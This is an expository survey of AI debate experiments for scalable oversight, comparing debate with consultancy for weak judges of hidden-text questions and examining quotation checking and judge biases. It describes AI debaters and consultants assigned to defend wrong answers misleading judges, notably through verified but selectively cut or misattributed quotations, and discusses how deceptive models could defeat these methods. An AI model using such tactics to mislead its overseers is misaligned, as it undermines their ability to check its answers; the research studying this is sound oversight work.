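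GPT-4's weakness as an advocate no longer reflects current models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations with members of the public about British policy, the models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Changing someone's opinion on policy is a different task from defending an answer about a story. The models also led because they wrote more, nearly 300 words per message against the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. The New York rules capped every debater's turn at 750 characters, so a current model would probably have less of an advantage there.

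## Debates between language models

In the New York experiment, human judges did no better after GPT-4's debates than after its consultancies. A few months later, in experiments run between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debates between language models, with both human and model judges. They put more work into the debaters, rewriting the instructions many times and having the models draft several versions of each argument. They also compared the two methods more fairly. The New York consultancies had started months after the debates, but Khan and colleagues had every judge do both in a random order. They also rotated the questions so that one judge saw a question as a debate and another saw it as a consultancy.

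### How the models argued

The debaters were two copies of one model, given the same instructions except for the answer each had to defend. The instructions told them to explain the story's background in the first of the three rounds, attack the opponent's case in the second and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. Without this advice, they often just repeated themselves. Before writing an argument, a debater planned it in a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent could read.

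Each argument in a debate could be at most 150 words long, which limited a whole debate to 900 words. A consultant, who had no opponent, could write 300 words per round, so the maximum a judge had to read was the same in both settings. The researchers introduced this rule partway through their pilot experiments to make sure that debate didn't do better simply because its transcripts were longer. For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen candidates for every argument, and a second GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, picked the one it found most convincing. Consultants' arguments were chosen the same way.

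In one published transcript, the debaters disagree about a hike that a girl named Teena takes with her neighbour Eddie. The correct answer is that they look for uranium, find none and eat their lunch, and the distractor is that Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. The dishonest debater opened with a genuine quotation of Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. In the second round the honest debater pointed out that Eddie says this later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking him to "explain what a radioisotope is". A consultant defending the distractor could have used the same quotation with no opponent to point out when Eddie said it. Khan and colleagues present this debate as a success, so it shows the method at its best.

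Models defending a wrong answer often conceded even when their instructions forbade it, which makes debate look better than it is. If the dishonest debater always conceded, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the method would be useless for supervising a model that did not concede. The researchers tried giving the dishonest debater separate instructions with tips on deception. Judge accuracy rose, but usually because the debater conceded. They returned to one set of instructions for both sides, and chose between versions by how often a debater won instead of how often the judge was right. Concessions remained easy to trigger, and rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions caused them on a further 3% of the questions.

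### The judges and their questions

GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B acted as judges. The researchers tested these models on 400 questions. People could judge only one question per story, so the final test for human judges had 47 questions, which the model judges also answered.

The human judges came from Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, and earned $35 an hour. Thirty people spent the first week practicing on easy questions about magazine articles, and saw the correct answer after each verdict. In the second week they judged 24 hard questions about the science fiction stories without seeing the answers. The researchers then kept 21 of the 30 people, dropping those whose verdicts agreed least with the other judges' or whose written explanations were poor. They did not select for accuracy because a supervisor who needed debate would not know the correct answers.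 They later found that ranking people by agreement gave very similar results to ranking them by accuracy.

Over the next five weeks the 21 judges tried seven variations of the experiment. The final test took another four weeks and produced 953 verdicts. The models wrote a new transcript for every verdict, so two people who judged the same question under the same rules read different arguments. In some sessions the judge could question the models between rounds, and in others the judge only read a finished transcript. In consultancies that the judge read as finished transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions.

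### What the judges got right

The table gives judge accuracy for the two main kinds of judge.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The 60% figure for people comes from the separate 24-question run in January 2024, not from the main test. The 89% figure comes from the QuALITY paper, because Khan and colleagues did not ask their own judges to read the stories.

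Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 22 percentage points when the judge was GPT-4-Turbo and by 10 points when the judges were people. The GPT-4-Turbo gap is less informative because the model did so poorly with consultancy. Its 54% accuracy was barely above what it would have scored by always believing the consultant. People were much better at resisting consultants, and debate still improved their accuracy.

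The gain for people was statistically significant, both when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). But each question received four to eight verdicts under each set of rules, and verdicts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the 953 verdicts provide less evidence than verdicts on 953 separate questions would. The pilot experiments add evidence because they used other questions, and in some cases other models and word limits. Judges were right in 86% to 92% of the debates they read as finished transcripts, depending on the experiment, and debate beat consultancy every time the researchers compared them.

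Judges' accuracy varied widely when a consultant defended the wrong answer, and much less in debates or with honest consultants. Of the 21 judges, 16 answered a survey after one of the pilots, and three quarters of those said debates were easier to judge than consultancies. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked important evidence.

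Debate helped less when the model judge was weaker. Valentine, a co-author, later wrote in a forum comment that debate clearly beat the alternatives with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear effect with GPT-3.5. On the 400 questions, the paper reports that debate beat consultancy with every model judge. The two accounts are compatible if the advantage was too small to show up on 47 questions, where a model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low.

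### How much of the gap debate closed

Khan and colleagues define performance gap recovered as the share of the accuracy gap between the naive judge and the expert judge that a method closes.

For GPT-4-Turbo as the judge of debates, whose unrounded accuracy was 75.6%, this is

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 = 0.62

so debate recovered 62% of what the judge lost by not seeing the story. Consultancy recovered about 13%. On the 400 questions the researchers put the figure for debate at about 60%. Stronger model judges recovered more of the gap from debates and less of it from consultancies.

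With the figures in the table, people recovered

(88 − 60) / (89 − 60) = 28 / 29 = 0.97

People who never saw the story scored almost as high as the 89% reported for people who had read it carefully, but that ceiling is almost certainly too low for this comparison. It describes QuALITY's hard questions in general, with four options each. Khan and colleagues had filtered the questions and removed two of the wrong options, and they expected people with the text to score above 89%.

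The researchers' own data suggest that 89% is not the ceiling for readers who have the whole story. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Readers with the whole story should do at least as well as a group that has seen only quotations from it. The best figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried several ways of combining verdicts on the same 47 questions, but it is still well above 89%.

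| Assumed human accuracy with the full text | Recovered by debate | Recovered by consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 89% (QuALITY paper) | 97% | 62% |
| 92.5% (same as GPT-4-Turbo) | 86% | 55% |
| 98% (best combined verdicts) | 74% | 47% |
| 100% | 70% | 45% |

The naive score matters too, though less. If people had scored 50% without a transcript instead of 60%, debate would have recovered 76% of the gap with a ceiling of 100%, and 97% with a ceiling of 89%. People did better than GPT-4-Turbo's 62% by 8 to 35 points, depending on these assumptions. The model's figure is more reliable because the researchers measured its naive and expert scores themselves.

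### Biases of the model judges

A model judge can change its verdict when the experimenter swaps the order of the two answers. Khan and colleagues saw this most strongly in GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they had the model judge every debate twice, once in each order, and counted both verdicts. They left "A" and "B" out of the debaters' instructions so that a program could swap the two sides of a finished debate. A judge that always chose the first answer would then be right in one order and wrong in the other, and would score 50%. Swapping keeps the bias from distorting the measured accuracy but does not make the judge less biased.

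Model judges also preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse. The researchers noticed this while testing a method in which a debater revises its argument after reading criticism. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the revision or the length made the difference. In a small tournament, debaters told to write 300 words were more persuasive to GPT-4-Turbo than those told to write 100. Partly for this reason, debaters aimed for 100 words, and a program rejected drafts shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

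Neither remedy deals with overconfidence. The researchers measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, using the same transcripts that people had judged. It was consistently overconfident, and in consultancies its accuracy was low even on the verdicts it was most confident about. When swapping the answers changed its verdict, it usually became less confident. But the researchers found that in 25% of cases it reversed its verdict and was still more than 98% confident. A supervisor who checked only the verdicts that the model was unsure about would miss these reversals.

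Taking the majority of three verdicts raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in judging debates by about four points, but slightly lowered its accuracy on consultancies. Showing it four example debates with the correct answers added about six points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gained nothing from examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved to the level of Claude 2.1 when the researchers trained it on 569 examples from the New York debates to name the correct answer. Training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse.

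More recent models still have some of these problems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested several sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's models as judges on four datasets. Stronger judges were less biased towards position and length, but were still biased. Replacing a judge with the next larger or newer one gave a reliable improvement only once, between the two smallest Qwen3 models. The paper also found that repeated verdicts from one model add little when its errors are correlated, so the gain from majority voting in 2024 may not carry over to other judges. It did not study debates over hidden stories, but swapping the answers and limiting their length still seem sensible there.

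### How well people knew when they were right

The human judges gave each answer a probability from 5% to 95%, in steps of five points, and could not choose 50%. The researchers first showed them a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many judges misunderstood it and thought the best strategy was always to be as confident as possible. The researchers then removed the score, told the judges to aim for accurate confidence, and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

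In the final test, people judging debates were underconfident. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions in finished debates, and 94% of them were correct. Since the judges' overall accuracy was 88%, roughly three quarters of their other verdicts must also have been correct, though they had given those answers a probability of 70% at most. At every confidence threshold, the verdicts that met it were more accurate for debates than for consultancies. Judges of debates also had lower Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome.

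In New York, by contrast, people were overconfident above 90%. The calibration training may explain some of the difference. The scale probably explains some too, because even a judge who was certain could report no more than 95%, which makes overconfidence harder. A supervisor could have used these judges' doubts to decide which answers needed a second opinion, but could not have relied on GPT-4-Turbo's doubts in the same way.

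### Reruns of the experiment

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the experiment for an online course in AI alignment. He used the original code and asked 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The run took about four hours and cost about 60 dollars. To save money, he had the debaters and consultants write one version of each argument instead of sixteen. The judge got 40% right without help, 82.5% after a debate and 85% when it could read the story.

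With consultants, the judge was right 97.5% of the time when they defended the correct answer and 32.5% when they defended the wrong one. The average is 65%, although Fleming gives it as 57.5%. The judge sided with the consultant in 66 of the 80 consultancies, the same weakness as in the original experiment. Debate's lead over consultancy is borderline significant (p is about 0.05), and the naive score of 40% is probably bad luck, since guessing would give 50%. The rerun supports the original result for the same model and shows that debate can help without best-of-16, but it did not test whether the result holds for newer models.

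Kenton and colleagues built their own version of the experiment, also with three rounds by default, and ran two consultancies on every question, one for each answer. Judges could not question the debaters, because Khan and colleagues had found that this did not help human judges. Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks with no hidden text. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly on those tasks. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* also takes its questions from QuALITY and measures win rate and judge accuracy in the same way, but it uses them to develop better debating strategies.

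Khan and colleagues' scores reflect what models could do at the start of 2024. Their strongest judge was GPT-4-Turbo, but its successor, GPT-4o, is one of the weaker judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments. Judges that cannot see the text might well be more accurate today, but the naive and expert scores would also have to be measured again to calculate how much debate contributed.

The original experiment and Fleming's rerun both used only debaters that had been trained to be honest. Khan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a model willing to deceive might defend the wrong answer better than theirs did. Fleming had planned to use a version of Meta's Llama without this training, but could not get his modified code to work in time.

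## Whether the contest helps, or only hearing both sides

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, by 22 points when GPT-4-Turbo judged and by 10 when people did. But a debate differs from a consultancy in three ways at once. The judge hears a case for the other answer. The advocate making that case knows the story and is arguing to win, so it may point out what the first advocate left out. And each side can reply to the other over several rounds.

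In the debate about Hask, B would probably have quoted the log entry about the ice even without seeing A's argument, because it was the best evidence for B's answer. B brought up the four cups to counter A's claim that Hask wanted no company, and might have left them out otherwise. But replying also helped A, who invented the well only after reading B's quotation from the log. A judge who saw just the two opening statements would never have heard of the well. Whether replies help the judge depends on which side makes better use of them.

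### Whether consultancy is too easy to beat

Consultants defend the wrong answer on half of the questions, so a judge who cannot tell when they are lying scores 50%. A method that also presents the case for the right answer should easily do better, which is why Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. However, that model has not been instructed to defend the wrong answer half of the time.

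A method can also beat consultancy because consultancy makes judges less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading arguments by AI models. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final scores differ by ten points, but debate improved accuracy by only seven.

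Like the New York team, Kenton and colleagues keep the even split to simulate the worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and so the training does not favor right answers. On this view, the split tests how badly a judge can be misled and does not predict that AI systems will be wrong half the time.

Some algebra gives another reason to keep the split. Let r be the share of consultancies in which the judge accepts a right answer, and w the share in which the judge accepts a wrong one. With half of the consultants on each side, judge accuracy is

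A = ½r + ½(1 − w)

which rearranges to r − w = 2A − 1. The difference r − w is how much more often a consultant wins by defending the right answer, so it indicates how strongly training on these verdicts would push a model towards the truth. GPT-4-Turbo judged 54% of the consultancies correctly, which makes the difference 8 points. It judged 76% of the debates correctly, so the honest debater won 76% of the time and the dishonest one 24%, a difference of 52 points. A consultant facing this judge had almost nothing to gain by telling the truth.

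*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people who judge answers that an AI has chosen to defend, cites a critique of assigned consultancy that proposed measuring how well a method encourages truth-telling over deception. Accuracy under an even split between right and wrong answers is already a rough version of this measure. It is less informative about an advocate that mostly means well but is sometimes mistaken. Studying that case requires letting the advocate choose its own answer.

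### Letting the advocate choose

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest comparison of debate and consultancy up to 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million calls to language models. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. One was QuALITY, another used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third was a version of the science benchmark GPQA in which the text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge could see everything the debaters could.

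Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultants. When it debated, it wrote four drafts of each argument and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. When the experimenters assigned the answers to be defended and hid the article, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or with no help, except that Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better after a debate than alone. Every judge did best when it could read the article.

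For the open-role experiment, Kenton and colleagues reused existing arguments. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, giving it the article if there was one, and treated its answer as the one it would choose to defend. Of the two consultancies on each question, they kept only the one that defended this answer. In the debates, they called the debater on this side the protagonist. The chosen answer was right 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden article, 84% on text tasks with nothing hidden, and 71% on questions about images.

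This procedure removes no debates, because every debate has a debater on each side, so overall judge accuracy in open debate should be the same as in the ordinary debates. It removes only consultancies. When the judge cannot see the article, it removes the consultancy defending the wrong answer on 88% of the questions, which makes the judge's task much easier.

Open consultancy beat open debate overall on the tasks with a hidden article. The objection to the baseline is therefore partly right, because a lone advocate that may choose its answer can leave the judge better informed than a debate does. But the judges contributed little to this result. They agreed with consultants more often than with protagonists, and they were about as convinced by consultants that had chosen the wrong answer as by those that had chosen the right one. Compared with consultancy, judges in debates were somewhat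 less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

Mistaken consultants also misled judges more often in the open version than when the experimenters had assigned the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions Gemini gets wrong are harder than average for both Gemini and the judge. If so, averages over all questions make a judge look safer than it is when the advocate is mistaken.

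These wrong choices were honest mistakes by a model that its developers had trained to be truthful. A model trying to deceive would instead give false answers to the questions on which it expected the judge to believe it. The experiment therefore shows how often the judge accepts an advocate's mistakes under each method, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate lies.

### How the better method depends on the advocate

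Kenton and colleagues show the accuracies for right and wrong choices only in a chart, so the numbers in this example are invented to match the pattern. Suppose that in open consultancy the judge gives the correct answer 95% of the time when the advocate has chosen rightly and 20% when it has chosen wrongly. In open debate the figures are 85% and 60%. If the advocate is right with probability p, overall accuracy is

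consultancy: 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p)

debate: 0.85p + 0.60(1 − p)

| Advocate right | Open consultancy | Open debate | Always agreeing with the advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| 88% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 88% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 70% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 70% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 50% |

Debate lowers accuracy by 10 points when the advocate is right and raises it by 40 when the advocate is wrong. It is more accurate overall when the advocate is wrong on more than one question in five, because the two effects cancel at that rate (10 × 0.8 = 40 × 0.2). Apart from any difference in question difficulty, the 50% row matches the comparison with assigned consultancy, and it shows why debate's lead there is so large.

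Overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the advocate chooses the right answer on 88% of 1,000 questions and the wrong one on the other 120. In consultancy, the judge accepts 96 wrong answers and rejects 44 right ones, making 140 mistakes. In debate, the judge accepts only 48 wrong answers but rejects 132 right ones, making 180 mistakes. Debate may still be the better choice if a supervisor can recheck the rejected answers. Otherwise consultancy is better, and accepting all of the advocate's answers is better still, with 120 mistakes.

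Kenton and colleagues think it matters most that a weak judge notices when the stronger model is wrong, because they eventually want to use the verdicts for training, and a model would learn to repeat any wrong answer the judge accepts. The share of right answers could also fall from 88%. If an advocate gains as much approval from a wrong answer as from a right one, training would do nothing to keep that share up, and the comparison could move down the table. A supervisor who cannot check the answers would not notice.

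### Two advocates who never answer each other

In open consultancy, the judge still hears only one side. To separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the contest between them, an experimenter can give the judge two advocates who argue for opposite answers but never see each other's arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried two versions of this on 433 hard QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge.

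The advocates were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, that the researchers trained to persuade the judge. Each advocate made two speeches. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they trained on the verdicts of human judges, because the ordinary version agreed with even an untrained consultant 72% of the time. They also told the judge to reject the consultant's answer if a consultant defending the correct answer should have had better arguments.

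In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads the two consultants' arguments separately and gives a probability for each, and the experimenters combine the two verdicts. Suppose the consultant for the thin ice leaves Hask's judge 90% confident in that answer, and the consultant for the wish to be alone leaves the judge 70% confident in the other, which implies 30% for the thin ice. One verdict is right and the other is wrong. Averaging them gives the thin ice (90 + 30) / 2 = 60%, so the better case wins even though the judge was too trusting both times.

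In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together and gives a single verdict. It is a debate without replies.

The researchers also split the questions by difficulty. They let an early version of their debating model choose which answer to defend, and called a question easy if the model chose the correct one, which it did for 66% of questions. The table gives judge accuracy.

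| Method | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, separate verdicts averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Judges were nine percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant. Hearing two advocates who never answered each other was enough to gain seven of those points. Averaging the two separate verdicts gained four, and letting the judge compare the arguments directly gained three more. Only debate gained the last two points, about nine questions out of 433.

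Even those two points may not come from the replies. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for debates with one speech per side and no replies, and judges were just as accurate as in debates with replies. A one-speech debate looks the same to the judge as a double consultancy. The only difference is that the debate models learned to argue against an opponent. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training, but more accurate with the debaters in the second half. So part of the benefit of an opponent may come during training, and the results for finished arguments cannot measure that part.

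Most of debate's advantage over two consultants came from the hard questions, where it led by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easy ones. The researchers define hard questions as those on which a model choosing its own answer would have defended the wrong one, so these are where a supervisor most needs help. But that lead amounts to only five or six of about 147 hard questions. The researchers give no significance test for it, and it cannot show whether the replies or the training made the difference.

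Khan and colleagues had no such baseline, so their 22-point gap cannot be divided in the same way. Part of the gap probably arose because their judge trusted consultants too much. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues trained was right 68% of the time when it heard a consultant, compared with 54% for Khan and colleagues' judge, but the two experiments also used different advocates and questions.

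The judges' errors in Khan and colleagues' human experiments also suggest that hearing the other side matters most. The researchers read all 161 wrong verdicts and labelled the causes, often more than one per verdict. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges got 22% of consultancies wrong, so this happened in about 16% of all consultancies. A second advocate could have supplied that evidence without replying to the first.

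Judges got 12% of the debates wrong, and in 26% of those the honest debater had not responded adequately to the opponent's arguments. Better replies could therefore have corrected the verdict in at most about 3% of all debates. The labels cover only mistakes, so they can't be used to count the correct verdicts that depended on a good reply.

### Whether replies help the judge

If debaters write their opening statements at the same time, a one-round debate contains no replies. Model judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues still did best after one or two rounds. When the researchers extended debates to up to six rounds on 400 questions, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round. They used three rounds in their main experiments because that was the fewest that let debaters both criticise and answer criticism, and because some judges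 in New York had stopped too early.

They suggest that the dishonest debater may become more persuasive to model judges as a debate goes on, but some of their other data point the other way. The GPT-4-Turbo that chose among candidate arguments rated the dishonest debater's drafts lower in later rounds and the honest debater's drafts higher. Perhaps the later speeches did favour the truth, but a strong judge learned little from them beyond what it had already worked out from the openings, while a weak judge lost track of the longer exchange.

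Consultancies, by contrast, became more accurate with more rounds, because both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, the dishonest ones more so. Khan and colleagues think the judge's questions made it less inclined to agree with the consultant. A longer conversation therefore seems more useful when the judge has only one side to question.

On the same 400 questions, every model judge was less accurate after debates in which GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, had questioned the debaters than after debates without such questioning. Human judges did equally well with or without it, which surprised the researchers because people could have directed the debaters to the point they were unsure about.

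Kenton and colleagues cut both debates and consultancies from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on judge accuracy. They also compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which the second debater in each round has already read the opponent's latest argument. The second debater has the last word, which should matter if replies matter, but again they found no significant difference. They call the result on the number of rounds a mildly negative sign for debate, but say training might teach models to use the extra rounds better. They suspect that on QuALITY the opening statements already settle most questions, so pointing out flaws in the opponent's case adds little.

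These four results come from different models and judges, so it is unlikely that replies had a large effect that all of them missed. But replies may still be able to help, because the models may have been bad at making them. In one transcript from Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters disagree about whether a family in a story is travelling to colonise new planets or to make money. In the second round, each accuses the other of relying on a "misinterpretation" of a character's words. A judge who can't see the story can't tell which accusation is true. A reply is useful to such a judge if it contains a new quotation or shows a contradiction in what the opponent has written, but these replies mostly argued over the meaning of quotations the judge had already read.

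Judges can also ignore a good reply. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge, that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Better judges might therefore benefit from replies that this judge did not use.

Human judges may benefit from hearing the debaters reply to each other. None of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they usually made up their mind after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. In the New York debate about *The Cool War*, a quotation that the honest debater produced only in the third round made the judge almost certain of the right answer. But a judge who feels helped by more rounds is not necessarily more accurate. Neither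 team had people judge two advocates who never saw each other's arguments, so the effect of the replies on human judges is still unmeasured, at least when the text is hidden.

### When the advocates may change their minds

Debaters must defend a fixed answer, even after seeing that it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests a method in which the two models can concede. Its experiments hide no text from the judge, so they are evidence about judges who lack skill rather than information. However, they include both debate and a condition with two consultants who never interact.

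Jiang, Chen and colleagues gave two pairs of strong models expert-level questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 cases in which the two models in a pair disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model defended the answer it had given. The main judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, which averaged 19.6% on these questions without help.

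In the new method, disagreement resolution, the models also exchange arguments for up to five rounds, but both aim to find the right answer. In each round, a model looks for the crux, the premise or step where the two arguments differ, and then either keeps its own answer or adopts the other model's. The exchange stops when they agree, and the judge reads it and answers the question.

Judges averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution, 57.0% with two consultants who never interacted and 49.2% with debate. Choosing between the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%, so on average the debates did not help these judges. Debate did worse than the two separate consultants in eight of the twelve combinations of question set, judge and pair of models. It did worst on Humanity's Last Exam, where it trailed them by 12 to 23 points. On GPQA with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate beat the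 consultants by about three points with both pairs of models. With stronger judges, debate also did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

This suggests that a contest can leave a weak judge worse off than just hearing both sides, because the judge has to follow five rounds of technical dispute. The finding does not carry over directly to stories the judge cannot see, where the judge can still understand every quotation. In that setting, Arnesen and colleagues found debate two points ahead of two separate consultants, with a judge that was stronger than the debaters in everything except access to the text.

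The judges contribute little to the success of disagreement resolution. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the two models agree on the correct answer. A judge who knew which model of each pair was more accurate on these questions, and always chose its initial answer, would have averaged 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than with disagreement resolution.

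Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason in good faith, and say a dishonest model would defeat both debate and their own method. The experiments on hidden stories instead have one debater defend a false answer, and test whether the other can keep the judge from accepting it. Under disagreement resolution, two models that wanted the judge to accept a false answer would only have to agree on it.

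## Quotations and their verification

A judge who has not read the story has to take most of what the debaters write on trust, but a program or interface checks their quotations against the text. Researchers were already using quotations as evidence before the debate experiments of 2023. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) ran debates about reading passages in which the debaters could only select statements from the text and wrote no arguments. In *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), including Irving, who had proposed debate four years earlier, worked on models that support their answers with quotations. In the later experiments on hidden stories, debaters both quote and argue, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps the judge.

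### How the checker works

Khan and colleagues tell each debater to put markers around any words it copies from the story. A program then strips the punctuation from each marked passage and from the whole story, converts both to lower case, and searches the story for the exact passage. It replaces the debater's markers with ones that mean "verified" if it finds the passage and "unverified" if it doesn't. The program ignores anything in ordinary quotation marks, and the judge is told to distrust those passages too. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

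Write N(x) for a text x without its punctuation and capitals. A quotation q passes if

N(story) = u + N(q) + v

for some strings u and v, which are everything that comes before the quotation and everything after it. The checker guarantees that u and v exist, and the judge sees neither. Whatever would show who is speaking, when, or whether the next line takes it all back is in u and v.

The program ignores punctuation and looks for the quoted words side by side in the text, so it can fail to verify an honest quotation and can verify a distorted one. In the invented story about Hask, Debater B might quote "He turned the core over in his hands once more, and reached for the switch" but replace "once more" with three dots to save space. The program would not find the remaining words side by side, and would mark the quotation as unverified. Suppose Hask tells a pilot over the radio, "No, visitors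 are welcome here." Debater A could quote "No visitors are welcome here", and the program would verify it, because only a comma is missing.

In the New York experiment, the judge also learned roughly where each quotation came in the story. The transcripts that Michael and colleagues published give numbers for each quotation's position, and a panel beside the debate listed the quotations in story order. In the debate about *The Cool War*, the judge could therefore confirm that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story than the opponent's. Khan's judges had no such numbers, so when the debaters disagreed about whether Eddie explained isotopes during the hike or afterwards, the honest one had to find a line that placed the conversation at dinner.

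Debaters also see the marks from the next round onwards. They are told that the judge will penalise unverified quotations and repeated arguments, and will reward a debater who exposes a misleading quotation. They are also advised to point out when their opponent has quoted nothing. When a debater writes sixteen drafts, the program checks the quotations in all of them before another model picks the most convincing, so a draft with an invented quotation is less likely to be picked.

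### What a genuine quotation can hide

One debate that Khan and colleagues published as a failure is about what a man named Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator, both visitors to Earth, tell each other their business. Paul is looking for a new source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The correct answer is that Paul wants a source of protein.

The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's line, "Scouting the place for thrill tourists", and claimed that Paul says it. The program verified the quotation because the words are in the story. The honest debater replied that the narrator says them, but it could not prove this because the quotation it used in all three rounds also left out who was speaking. That quotation ended just before Paul asks the narrator the same question in return, with the words "How about you?" Nine more words, extending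 into the narrator's answer, would have shown the judge where the speaker changes.

The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. One reason the judge gave was that the dishonest debater's line was fully highlighted as a quotation. The highlighting meant only that the words appeared in the text, but the judge took it as a reason to believe a false claim about who had said them.

Genuine quotations can also mislead when the advocate leaves out other relevant lines. In one consultancy, the question was why nobody in a town knows a man called Haron Gorka. The consultant argued that he was using a false name, and quoted several people who had never heard of him. The judge thought of the correct answer, that Gorka is a visitor from another star system, and asked about it. The consultant responded by quoting more townspeople who were baffled. The judge chose the false name with 55% confidence,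 without ever seeing a line in the story about travelling between star systems for centuries, which an opponent would have had good reason to quote.

The need to quote can expose a dishonest consultant. One consultant argued that a man named Conners was angry with his colleague Bridges because a senator had reprimanded Conners. The judge asked for a line that mentioned a senator, and then for one that showed the reprimand. The consultant found only a remark about Bridges getting a senator's secretary drunk, and eventually admitted that the text describes no direct confrontation. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence. If quotations had not been checked, the consultant could have made up a passage showing the reprimand.

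When quotations are marked with their positions in the text, the judge can ask for a particular part of it. In the New York experiment, the *Cool War* judge asked the dishonest debater for the whole passage around Pashkov's remark that he favoured disturbances near the United States. The debater supplied as much as the limit allowed, including the moment when Pashkov slips the Cubans' invoice into his pocket. This supported the other debater's claim that Pashkov meant to frame the Cubans.

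### Whether judges pay attention to the marks

Checking quotations against the text helps only if the judge acts on the result. With the first instructions Khan and colleagues wrote, their model judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, so a debater could have won with quotations it had made up.

The researchers tested this on 150 questions by editing finished debates. They left the debaters' words unchanged and either relabelled one side's genuine quotations as unverified or removed the markers altogether. Under the original instructions, the judge was about equally accurate whichever side they edited. They then gave the judge a longer explanation of the quotation system and told it to consider, before deciding, whether verified quotations gave it reason to trust each debater. With these instructions, accuracy was high when they had relabelled the dishonest debater's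 quotations and low when they had relabelled the honest debater's.

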